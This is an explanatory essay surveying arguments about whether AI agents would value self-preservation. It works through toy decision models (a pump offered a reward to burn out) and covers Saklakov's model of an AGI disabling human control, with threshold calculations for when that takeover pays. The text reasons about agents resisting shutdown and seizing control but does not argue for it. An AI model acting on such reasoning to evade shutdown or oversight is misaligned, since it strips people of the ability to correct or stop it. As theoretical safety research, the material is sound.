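# Self-preservation as an instrumental goal, and its conflict with short-term reward

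## What the claim says, and the terms needed to test it

Self-preservation is an instrumental goal for an AI system when the system works to keep itself running because running helps it achieve something else. Since about 2008, some researchers have argued that systems with very different purposes would share this goal, because a system that has stopped can do nothing more to achieve its purpose. The argument matters chiefly because a machine with a reason to keep running also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

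The claim raises two questions that people often answer together. The first is whether continued operation is useful for most goals. The second is whether an agent acts on that usefulness when an immediate reward or its current task favors doing something else. Answering yes to the first does not settle the second, since someone may agree that sleep helps with nearly everything she wants to do and still stay up to finish a film. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes Goal Realization (certain things would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals) from Goal Pursuit (a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things), and holds that Goal Pursuit is harder to establish.

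### Where the idea came from

The modern form of the argument comes from Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. Omohundro lists several tendencies, including self-protection, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The claim is therefore about what happens by default, and it allows that a designer could build a system without the tendency.

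*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 workshop talk, illustrates the point with a chess robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it would rate any action that lets this happen very low, even if nobody had given it a fear of death. The talk assumes that the robot takes whichever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, but makes no assumption about whether it runs on neural networks or theorem provers. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the argument to a single conditional about chess.

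Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the observation into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the first example. If an agent's goal concerns the future, the agent can often help achieve it by still being around then, so it has a reason now to try to survive. Bostrom was wary of the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might occasionally resist. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file taxes, for example, even though most people file them and doing so prevents trouble that would interfere with much else they want.

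The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (June 2016), he argued that a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, although neither nature nor any designer had given it a wish to live. He put this more briefly on a 2017 workshop slide: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, add that the reasoning applies even to a robot that is otherwise completely indifferent between life and death. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) quotes a passage from Russell's later book *Human Compatible* that extends the point to more or less any definite objective, and stresses the "more or less." An agent whose main goal is its own shutdown would be an exception, and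 Conitzer considers building one on purpose.

### The vocabulary

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on a goal or reward. A taxi driver at work is an agent, and so is a program that plays chess. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of methods for making sequences of decisions under reward, describes a loop in which the agent acts, receives an observation from its environment, updates its internal state, and acts again. The agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. For example, a taxi driver's policy might be to take the nearest fare unless the tank is below a quarter full, and in that case to refuel. When the agent is a machine, words like "want" and "value" are shorthand for how the calculation behind its choices ranks outcomes, and they imply nothing about feelings.

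A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with a final goal. Suppose a driver's final goal is to support her family. Keeping her tank full is an instrumental goal, because she needs fuel to earn money with her car. If she sold the car, she would stop caring about fuel.

Reward is the score an agent receives at one step, such as the fare for one trip. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, i.e. the night's takings. Agents in this literature usually aim at the return, so a driver of this kind will pass up a short fare now if driving empty to the airport brings in more by morning. Most models also discount. They multiply the worth of a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each further step of delay, so that the return becomes

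G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next one, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a fare of 10 that lies three trips away counts as 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. With γ = 0 only the present fare counts at all. One can read γ as impatience, but there is another reading that suits the subject better. If every trip carries a one-in-ten chance of a breakdown that ends the driver's career, and she can do nothing about it, then the fare three trips away reaches her with probability 0.9³, and the arithmetic comes out the same.

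The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, rewards and transitions, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. For example, where a taxi goes next depends on where it is and which fare the driver accepts, not on its earlier route. An absorbing state is one that an agent cannot leave. A wrecked car with no insurance is an absorbing state for the driver. Modellers often represent shutdown in the same way, as a state that leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 at every step. The 0 is a modelling choice that matters more than it may seem.

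Russell sketched a model of this sort in an online exchange recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Under the optimal policy, the agent presses the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and within the model it is one, provided that pressing the button does not itself reduce or delay the reward. If pressing it delayed the coffee by one step, an agent that discounts future reward would do better not to press it when the risk of shutdown was small enough.

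The remaining term is the horizon, which is how far ahead an agent's rewards or plans reach. The driver's horizon might be the end of her shift, or her retirement. In the same exchange, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, replied to Russell that the robot's motive for self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and anyone can then turn it off. This objection depends on the robot's horizon. It works if the robot's reward reaches no further than one cup, but is weaker if the robot has a standing duty to bring coffee every morning, because it always has another delivery to make.

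An agent's local objective is the reward or task it faces now, as distinct from what it could gain later. For a taxi driver with a nearly empty tank and a well-paying passenger at the kerb, the local objective is to take the fare, which conflicts with refuelling to keep driving.

### Three things that pass for self-preservation

People use the word "self-preservation" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others.

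An agent may want survival for its own sake, as a final goal. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on their own survival, but that a designer could build an artificial agent that places none on it. One of Conitzer's several speculations is that a sufficiently capable AI might start to care about self-preservation for its own sake, whatever objective its makers gave it.

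An agent may instead value its operation as a means to its other goals. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell describe this kind of self-preservation, which requires no separate survival module. The wiki essay *Instrumental convergence* compares it to air travel, where people buy tickets to get somewhere and not because they have an independent drive to buy tickets. The essay also gives the example of a strong chess program, which generally protects its pawns but sacrifices one when that gives the best chance of checkmate. Similarly, an agent that values its operation purely as a means should protect it when that serves its goals and give it up when that serves them better.

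Finally, a system may behave in a way that happens to prolong its operation without having any preference for survival. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives to its dock when the battery runs low may stay in service for years. But a designer wrote the docking rule, and the machine need not represent docking as a way to keep floors clean. Conitzer cites work on game-playing agents that learn from curiosity as experimental support for the idea that advanced AI may resist shutdown. These agents sought novelty, and they avoided dying even in games where death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become too familiar. This is weak support for a claim about shutdown, because death in the game did not end the agents' operation.

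Conitzer also describes a stranger hypothetical case, in which a language model delays its own shutdown without having survival as a goal. Suppose the model's instructions make quick shutdown its top objective and some other task its second, but its earlier training taught it always to complete every objective. It might put off the shutdown until it had done the other task as well as possible, and so run for longer than anyone intended.

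To tell which of these is going on, an observer has to change how much staying on helps the machine achieve its goal and see whether its behaviour changes too, because the machine could stay on in either case.

Bostrom points out that software agents can easily switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving one particular copy may matter little to them. If an agent's continued operation is only a means to its final goal, a duplicate or a capable successor that keeps working towards the same goal might do instead. It is simpler to begin with a single machine that nobody can copy.

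### A machine with an offer

Suppose a pump empties one tank of water at every step it runs and earns 1 unit of reward each time. At one step only, it can instead drive its motor far past the safe limit, which moves a lot of water immediately and earns a one-off reward B in place of that step's usual reward. The motor then burns out, and nobody repairs it. If the pump doesn't do this, it continues working as before. B can be any number, such as 3, 50 or a million.

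| Choice | Reward this step | Reward next step | Reward at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 1 | 1 | 1, as long as the horizon lasts |
| Accept | B | 0 | 0 |

This is a small Markov decision process, with the burnt-out motor as an absorbing state. The payment B is the local objective. The value of continued operation comes entirely from the rewards in the two right-hand columns, which the pump can collect only if it is still running. When B is 1 or less, there is no conflict, because accepting gains nothing even in the present step. When B is above 1, accepting increases the reward in the present step but forfeits the later rewards.

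While the pump is running normally, its rewards can't show whether its goal is to move water or to stay on, because each step of running brings in exactly one tank. The offer distinguishes the two goals. A pump that values operation only as a means to reward should give up the rest of its working life if the payment is large enough. If it also placed some final value on its own survival, it would require more than the lost tanks are worth. A pump with a fixed rule against overdriving its motor would refuse any payment, because the rule does not depend on B.

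Real systems are more complicated than the pump, and it is an open question how far a trained system computes anything like a return before it acts. For a machine that does maximise its return, we can work out how large B must be before it accepts, and how that figure changes with the discount factor and the horizon. The answer is a useful baseline for comparing other systems.

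## Why agents with different goals would value staying in operation

If we know how the pump earns its reward, we can see why running is useful to it. The instrumental convergence thesis is more ambitious because it concerns agents whose goals we don't know. Bostrom pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that's right, we can't infer from a machine's high intelligence whether its goal is to cure diseases or count grains of sand. We could still predict some of its behaviour if certain things were useful for both goals, and staying in operation is the most obvious candidate.

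### The argument step by step

Written out, the case for survival has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, the agent could do things later that would help achieve the goal, provided it is still running.
3. If the agent stopped, nothing else would do those things equally well.
4. The agent is capable enough to see this, and it tends to do what serves its goal.

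The agent therefore has a reason to stay in operation, and will tend to act on it unless it has a stronger reason not to. Bostrom doesn't state premise 3 explicitly, but the argument needs it, because an agent loses nothing by stopping if something else will finish the work. None of the premises specifies the goal, so the argument applies to agents with many different goals.

Omohundro's version of the argument starts from microeconomics. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises it, survival is one of four sub-goals, alongside becoming more efficient, keeping the main goal unchanged and acquiring resources.

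Bostrom claims only that agents with no final interest in their own survival would care about it "to some degree", under "a fairly wide range of conditions". A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise that survival would help it achieve its goals, so Bostrom mostly has in mind a superintelligent agent, one that reasons far better than any human. Even then, we can predict only that the agent will pursue an instrumental goal such as survival, not which actions it will take. Bostrom discusses tradeoffs more explicitly for technology and resources. An agent may leave a useful technology undeveloped if developing it would take too many resources or if the agent gives much less weight to the future than to the present. Equally powerful rivals further complicate the decision. Staying in operation can also require a lot of resources, so it seems reasonable to apply the same conditions to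 survival.

### Goals for which the argument weakens

LeCun pointed out to Russell that a robot that has delivered its only coffee has nothing left to do. Bostrom had already considered a similar case, in a footnote about an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but an agent that maximises expected utility continues for as long as no other action has higher expected utility. Bostrom makes this point about resources, but it also applies to survival, because a machine that is off can't check anything. The argument depends heavily on checking having no downside for the agent, though. If the remaining chance of a mistake is one in a million, another count can add at most a millionth of the value of the task. An agent that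 also cares a little about saving electricity would soon do better by switching itself off.

The argument can be weaker for an agent in a hurry, even before its task is over. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources first would be irrational for this agent, because it would only delay the milk. Elaborate self-protection also seems irrational, although the agent still has a reason to avoid being destroyed on the way.

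Premise 3 fails when a successor can complete the goal. Suppose the owner installs a second pump that drains the tanks just as fast. Shutting down the first pump then doesn't change the amount of water moved. Bostrom holds that for software that can copy itself, keeping its final goals intact is in a sense more fundamental than survival. But the successor has to share the goal, because a replacement that filled the tanks would be worse for the first pump's goal than no replacement. So an agent that places no final value on its own survival might still resist some replacements and welcome others.

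Sometimes an agent can serve its goal best by ending its own operation. For example, a rescue robot might be able to hold a fire door open for long enough only by burning out its motors. If it values operation purely as a means of saving people, it should compare the lives it would save at the door with those it would save later if it kept operating, and it might well choose the door. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports a theorem by Elliott Thornley that formalizes this kind of comparison. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has orderly preferences, plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen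 with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. Because the theorem treats both preferences symmetrically, it doesn't establish which is more common.

Finally, an agent that wants only its own shutdown would be an exception, and Conitzer considers building one on purpose. Gallow proves that there are many exceptions. If an agent can care about which choice it makes as well as about the results, then for any given option, infinitely many possible sets of desires would make that option the single best one. Gallow acknowledges that this doesn't count against the thesis, which is about what agents are likely to do.

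### Useful compared with what?

In all of these cases, the value of staying on depends on what would happen otherwise. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, builds a general objection on this dependence. People often say that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but they need to specify a baseline. Sharadin examines three candidates and finds that each one fails. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and a job applicant will get the post only if she makes no further move. Doing nothing obviously promotes her goal, yet it can't raise her chances above what they would be if she did nothing. Sharadin's remedy is to name the alternative every time:

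Doing X rather than Y promotes goal G if and only if Pr(G given X) > Pr(G given Y).

Some alarming claims look harmless once we specify the alternatives. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison, but that is a reason to fear him only if he often faces that choice. Sharadin's main target is the claim that nearly any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Extreme amounts help with almost any goal more than having none does, but agents will rarely have only those two options, and extreme amounts often help no more than moderate ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is no more likely to get it with a million dollars than with one.

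A defender of the original argument might reply that most of a superintelligence's possible goals would need extreme resources. Sharadin sees no reason to believe this, and adds that the argument was meant to work without assuming anything about what the goals are.

Sharadin says that the argument can be adjusted for other dangerous behaviour. It seems to have less force against the claim that machines would value survival, because a machine does face a choice between staying on and going off whenever someone reaches for the switch and it can interfere. But if the pump's owner wants to stop it for an hour of maintenance that will add years to its working life, the pump moves more water by stopping. And if resistance might fail and lead the owner to scrap the machine, the choice is between complying and taking that risk.

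### From what would help to what an agent seeks

Bostrom claims that survival would help agents achieve their goals (Goal Realization), "implying that" agents will seek it (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad denies that the second claim follows from the first, because an agent acts on all of its goals together and may refuse to sacrifice one for another. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but concern for the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law would stop Thorstad from robbing a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of getting caught.

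Gallow separates the two claims in the same way, using drawbacks instead of scruples. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get such things with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says a superintelligence would face few of them is already assuming something about its desires. This seems right, but drawbacks also vary with the situation, since an agent that can avoid shutdown by sending one message gives up less than one that has to abandon its task and flee.

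A third and much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would pursue some of these useful things to the point where success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they place at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

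Defenders answer that a machine might lack the scruples that keep people from robbing banks. Designers often reward a stand-in for what they want, and a system may also learn a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere. In one experiment that Thorstad cites, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and it ignored the chests in places with many keys. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they would become severe enough to support the catastrophic claim, partly because language models already show a good understanding of morality. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does as an agent in the middle of a task.

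The paper on the shutdown problem applies the same analysis to survival. Thorstad sets out the usual argument in three steps. Surviving would raise an agent's chances of achieving some goal, so an agent with that goal will probably pursue survival, and therefore it will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that the argument needs stronger premises in two places:

- Survival must serve the agent's whole set of final goals, and not just one of them. An agent might also value respect for human preferences, for example, which could favour letting people turn it off. Defenders therefore have to say what the set contains, how much weight each goal has, and how the agent settles conflicts.
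- If the conclusion is to support fears of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects), it has to hold in situations where the agent's own actions would cause one. Many final goals would suffer badly in such a catastrophe. Defenders would have to assume that the agent places no final value on things like human welfare, or that its other goals can outweigh them.

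Someone who only wants to know whether an agent would give up a reward to keep running doesn't need the premise about catastrophe. They still need the premise about the whole set of goals, because the reward on offer is one of the things the agent weighs.

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that artificial agents maximise something, but Heylighen (2026) rejects this assumption in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that a complete utility function is impossible and that this rules out the convergence argument. A shopper who cares about price, safety, sustainability and looks, for example, has no formula for weighing them against each other. In an open environment, the number of possible outcomes also grows too fast for any physical computer to evaluate them all. Heylighen adds that language models take their goals from users' prompts and lack the drive to maintain themselves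 that organisms evolved.

A defender can accept much of this objection. A taxi driver doesn't need a complete utility function to see that she will lose fares if she runs out of fuel. Heylighen draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who treats pursuing a goal as keeping many variables within acceptable limits, and a system also has to be running to do that. It doesn't matter where the goal came from, since Omohundro's chess robot has no drive to live either. The objection is stronger against the assumption that real agents will notice every instrumental reason they have and act on it.

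### Goals drawn at random

All of this leaves open how often agents with unknown goals would choose survival. Gallow tackles the question with a model. Call each complete way that history might go a world, W. An agent's desires give each world a number D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies them. If the agent performs act A, each world has some probability P_A(W) of coming about. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

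EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W), summed over all worlds W.

Gallow then draws the agent's desires at random, subject to three conditions. Averaged over draws, the agent likes every world equally. In any one draw, how much it likes a world is equally likely to be above or below that average by any given amount, and is independent of how much it likes other worlds.

Under these conditions, an agent with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, and the difference between the acts' expected utilities averages zero. If the only two options are staying on and shutting down, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. The same holds when an agent commits in advance to one whole plan over another.

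Gallow finds three biases when an agent has more options or faces a sequence of choices. One is that an agent with random desires tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result is more likely to be the agent's favourite, and also more likely to be its least favourite, than an act whose results are spread over many worlds, because averaging makes an extreme score less likely. Gallow doesn't think this bias helps the case for survival, since a highly disruptive agent might make the future less predictable by staying alive.

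Agents are also biased towards keeping their present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first alter its desires so that it is sure to pick *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two worlds it likes better, whereas changing them leads to a third world. When the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the agent's favourite is one of the two in which it keeps its desires.

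The remaining bias favors choices that leave more options later. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a later one. If there are five prizes in total, with values drawn from the same distribution, today's is the best one time in five, so an agent that knows the values of the later prizes waits four times out of five.

Gallow argues that we shouldn't give better than even odds to a randomly motivated agent promoting its own survival, even though a machine that is off makes no choices. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

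This example works only because the safe option leaves the agent with nothing more to decide. When someone is about to switch a machine off, staying on usually keeps its choices open, and the bias towards later choices then favours survival. A defender of the convergence thesis can also reply that the even-odds result compares one complete plan with another, while the thesis is about which first step an agent is likely to take. Suppose one plan begins with shutting down, nine begin with staying on, and all ten leave equally much to chance. An agent with random desires is as likely to prefer the shutdown plan to any particular one of the nine as the other way round, but the shutdown plan is the best of the ten only about one time in ten.

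The disagreement is partly about which decisions a real agent would face, and Gallow offers no probabilities for those. Gallow's third condition is also unrealistic, since it gives unrelated values to two histories that differ only in the colour of one paperclip. It isn't clear how a more realistic assumption would change the result. Even where there is a bias, it may be small. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they're unlikely to say either. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which cites the convergence thesis to support its own argument, concedes that Gallow finds no bias towards self-preservation and that the size of the biases is an open question.

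### Survival as a wider choice of outcomes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also gives agents random goals but reaches a conclusion more supportive of the thesis. The agent faces a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in a final outcome. At any point, its remaining strategies give it a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and calls this a substantive assumption. Tarsney chooses the random goals without treating any outcome as special in advance, and allows every type of preference except indifference to everything.

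Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions, one of which ranks higher on some scale such as power:

- Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one.
- It is strict if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- It is absolute if the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

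On the simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Power in this sense is strictly convergent, because the extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off and some agents will want them. It is absolutely convergent if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that every agent, whatever its preferences, can do a little better.

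A destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes, which is whatever happens without it. Tarsney supposes that an agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. If so, survival gives the agent every option that destruction does, and usually many more. This makes survival a strictly convergent instrumental goal, and typically an absolutely convergent one. An agent may also give something up or take some risk to survive. This partly supports Omohundro and Bostrom's view that agents with different goals would value self-preservation.

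Much depends on whether surviving and doing nothing amounts to the same thing as being destroyed. In Tarsney's model it does, because the agent cares only about final outcomes. Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choices, so the agent may value the two differently. An agent that cares only about paperclips would fit Tarsney's assumption fairly well, but one that objects to disobeying a shutdown order would not, since it could mind having disobeyed even if it then did nothing. Tarsney concedes that absolute convergence fails for agents with preferences about their own actions. But if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, and Tarsney expects the weaker forms of convergence to hold.

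These results have a more serious limit on what they can predict. Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still be reliably convergent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each position.

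| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent would probably choose. (Earlier theorems, including those that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, get more definite results by assuming more about the agent's rewards and environment.)

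Tarsney thinks we can infer more from instrumental convergence about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would find such power attractive unless its prospects were already very good or getting it meant giving up a great deal. We can infer less about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power and pursuing power often means giving up other things.

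Tarsney's simplest definition of power can't rank the pump's two choices, because each allows an outcome that the other rules out. If the pump accepts the offer and overdrives its motor, it moves a lot of water at once and then none. If it declines, it can supply water steadily for years. Whether the pump accepts depends on the size of B and on how much it now values the later tanks.

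## How discounting and time horizon set the value of survival

If the pump declines the offer and runs for ever, its return is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

A pump that maximises its return therefore burns out its motor for any B above 1/(1 − γ) and keeps it intact for any B below that. This threshold, which we can call the value of survival, is 10 tanks at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so a small change in γ can multiply it by ten.

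The threshold for accepting stays the same if the offer remains open. A pump that waits one step before accepting gets 1 + γB instead of B, which is more only if B is below 1/(1 − γ). So the pump either accepts immediately or never accepts.

With a fixed end date, survival is worth less as the date approaches. Suppose the pump doesn't discount, but its owner will scrap it after N more steps, counting the present one. Declining the offer is then worth N tanks, and this value falls by one tank at every step. The pump refuses an offer worth 50 tanks with 100 steps left and accepts it with 49 left. If the offer stays open until the end, the pump waits until its last step to accept, because it then gets all the earlier tanks as well.

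With a discount factor γ and N steps left before the end date, the value of survival is (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). With 100 steps left, that is about 63 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, it is almost exactly the 10 it would be if the pump ran forever, because rewards 100 steps away get almost no weight.

Some models use neither discounting nor a time horizon, and score an agent by its long-run average reward per step. A single reward followed by zeros for ever averages 0, however large the reward, while declining it averages 1, so this pump would decline any one-off reward. Thorstad quotes Turner and colleagues' conclusion that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. Turner and colleagues' theorems also address the separate question of how many goals favour staying on at a given γ. Long-run averaging is an extreme idealisation, though. No finite stretch of time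 affects the average, so the same pump could stand idle for the next million steps without lowering its score, and has no reason to pursue its local objective.

A longer horizon also changes which positions are worth having. If a robot in a maze doesn't yet know which squares will hold its rewards, we can rate each square by how well the robot could do from there, averaged over many random sets of rewards. In computer experiments with such mazes, all the junctions score about the same at γ = 0.01, because only the squares the robot can reach immediately matter. At γ = 0.99, the high scores are concentrated in a few squares near the centre, from which nothing is very far away. The same happens on an irregular grid of 220 squares. Several far-sighted robots might end up competing for those few squares, but these experiments had only one robot.

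### A chance of being switched off

Now suppose there is a hazard p, so that after each step somebody switches the pump off for good with probability p. As with the taxi driver's breakdowns, this works like extra discounting, so each step of delay now multiplies a reward by γ(1 − p). The value of continuing becomes

1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the pump's future is worth 50.25 tanks. The hazard has roughly halved the reward for which the pump would destroy itself, but it has also given the pump a reason to seek protection. Removing the hazard would make its future worth 100 tanks again, so the pump would give up as much as 49.75 tanks to do so. The two figures always add up to 1/(1 − γ). As the hazard rises, the pump would accept a smaller reward for destroying itself and give up more to remove the hazard.

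Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applies the same arithmetic to an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad, human-like abilities. In the model, the agent can disable human control at any step for a one-off cost C. The attempt always succeeds, and nobody can switch the agent off afterwards. Saklakov asks how large C can be before the agent would do better to leave human control in place.

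| γ | p | Price of survival under the hazard | Most the pump would pay to remove the hazard | Highest cost in Saklakov's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

The last two columns differ by exactly 1 because Saklakov's agent earns no ordinary reward during the step in which it takes control, whereas the pump keeps pumping while it secures protection. This difference hardly matters for a patient agent, but it can change whether a very impatient one protects itself. Saklakov concludes that an agent with γ = 0.5 wouldn't confront humans even if confrontation carried no penalty and the agent faced a 50% risk of shutdown at every step. That result depends entirely on the lost step, because any agent with γ above 0 would accept protection that took no time and carried no penalty.

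Saklakov also calculates how patient an agent must be for a takeover to be worthwhile when its only drawback is a lost turn. The threshold discount factor is γ = 1/(1 + √p), where p is the hazard. It is about 0.91 for a 1% hazard and never falls below 0.5.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that takeovers always succeed. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, then at γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, even an agent that faced no other penalty for trying would need a better than 51% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. The hazard may not stay fixed either. Elsewhere in the paper, Saklakov lets the humans respond, and if they can see that the agent would gain from confronting them, their best choice is to switch it off first.

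The hazard also makes it hard to infer an agent's patience from the offers it accepts, because an agent that readily gives up its future may simply expect to lose it anyway. Suppose one pump has γ = 0.9 and no hazard, and another has γ = 0.999 and a hazard of about 9.9% per step. Both would burn out their motors for anything over 10 tanks, so they would respond to the original offer in the same way. But the second pump would give up as many as 990 tanks to have its hazard removed, while the first would give up none because it has no hazard to remove.

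### Preferences that reverse

An agent may not know its hazard rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) builds on a 1998 result by Sozou about this case. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaged over those beliefs, its chance of still running after t steps is 1/(1 + kt). This curve drops quickly and then flattens, because an agent that has lasted a long time probably has a lower hazard rate. Discounting by such a curve is called hyperbolic, and some research suggests that people discount this way.

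With k = 1, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t). Suppose a machine will be offered a reward of 10 to shut down, and will receive 25 three steps later if it declines, ignoring any other rewards. Ten steps before the offer, the 10 is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the 25 is worth 25/14, or 1.79, so the machine plans to decline. It keeps this plan until one step before the offer, when both options are worth 5. When the offer arrives, the 10 is worth its full 10, but the 25 is still three steps away and is worth only 25/4, or 6.25, so the machine accepts.

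A machine that discounts exponentially, with a constant γ, can't reverse its plan like this. However far off the choice is, it compares 10 with 25γ³. It plans to decline if γ is above about 0.74 and to accept otherwise, and it follows that plan when the time comes.

If the hyperbolic machine can foresee that its preference will reverse, it has a reason to precommit by putting the short-term reward out of reach, perhaps by welding its speed limiter in place. Ten steps ahead, it would give up as much as 0.88 to do this, the difference between the two values at that point. A tester who makes the offer without warning would therefore see the machine give up its future for little reward, while one who announces the same offer ten steps in advance might see it protect itself.

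The reversal happens only if the machine restarts the same discount curve at every step. If its discounting comes from uncertainty about a fixed hazard, surviving for ten steps is evidence that the hazard is low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a formula for updating the machine's belief about the hazard. By that formula, the chance of lasting three more steps is 11/14, so the 25 is worth about 19.6 when the offer arrives, and the machine sticks to its plan.

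With hyperbolic weights, the value of survival to the original pump is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, with one term for each step left. This sum grows without limit, so a pump with an endless future would refuse any finite reward offered in exchange for its survival. But the sum grows so slowly that survival is worth about 7.5 with a thousand steps left and only about 14.4 with a million.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment that compared several kinds of discounting in a simulated agent that knew exactly how its environment worked. At each step, the agent chose between a reward of 4 and continuing along a six-step route that gave no reward until a final 1,000. Neither choice ended the agent's operation, so the experiment tested patience rather than survival. With exponential discounting,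 the agent always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less, for a total of 792 over 200 steps. When γ was 0.6 or more, it always followed the long route, for a total of 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered, probably because its search for the best plan was approximate.

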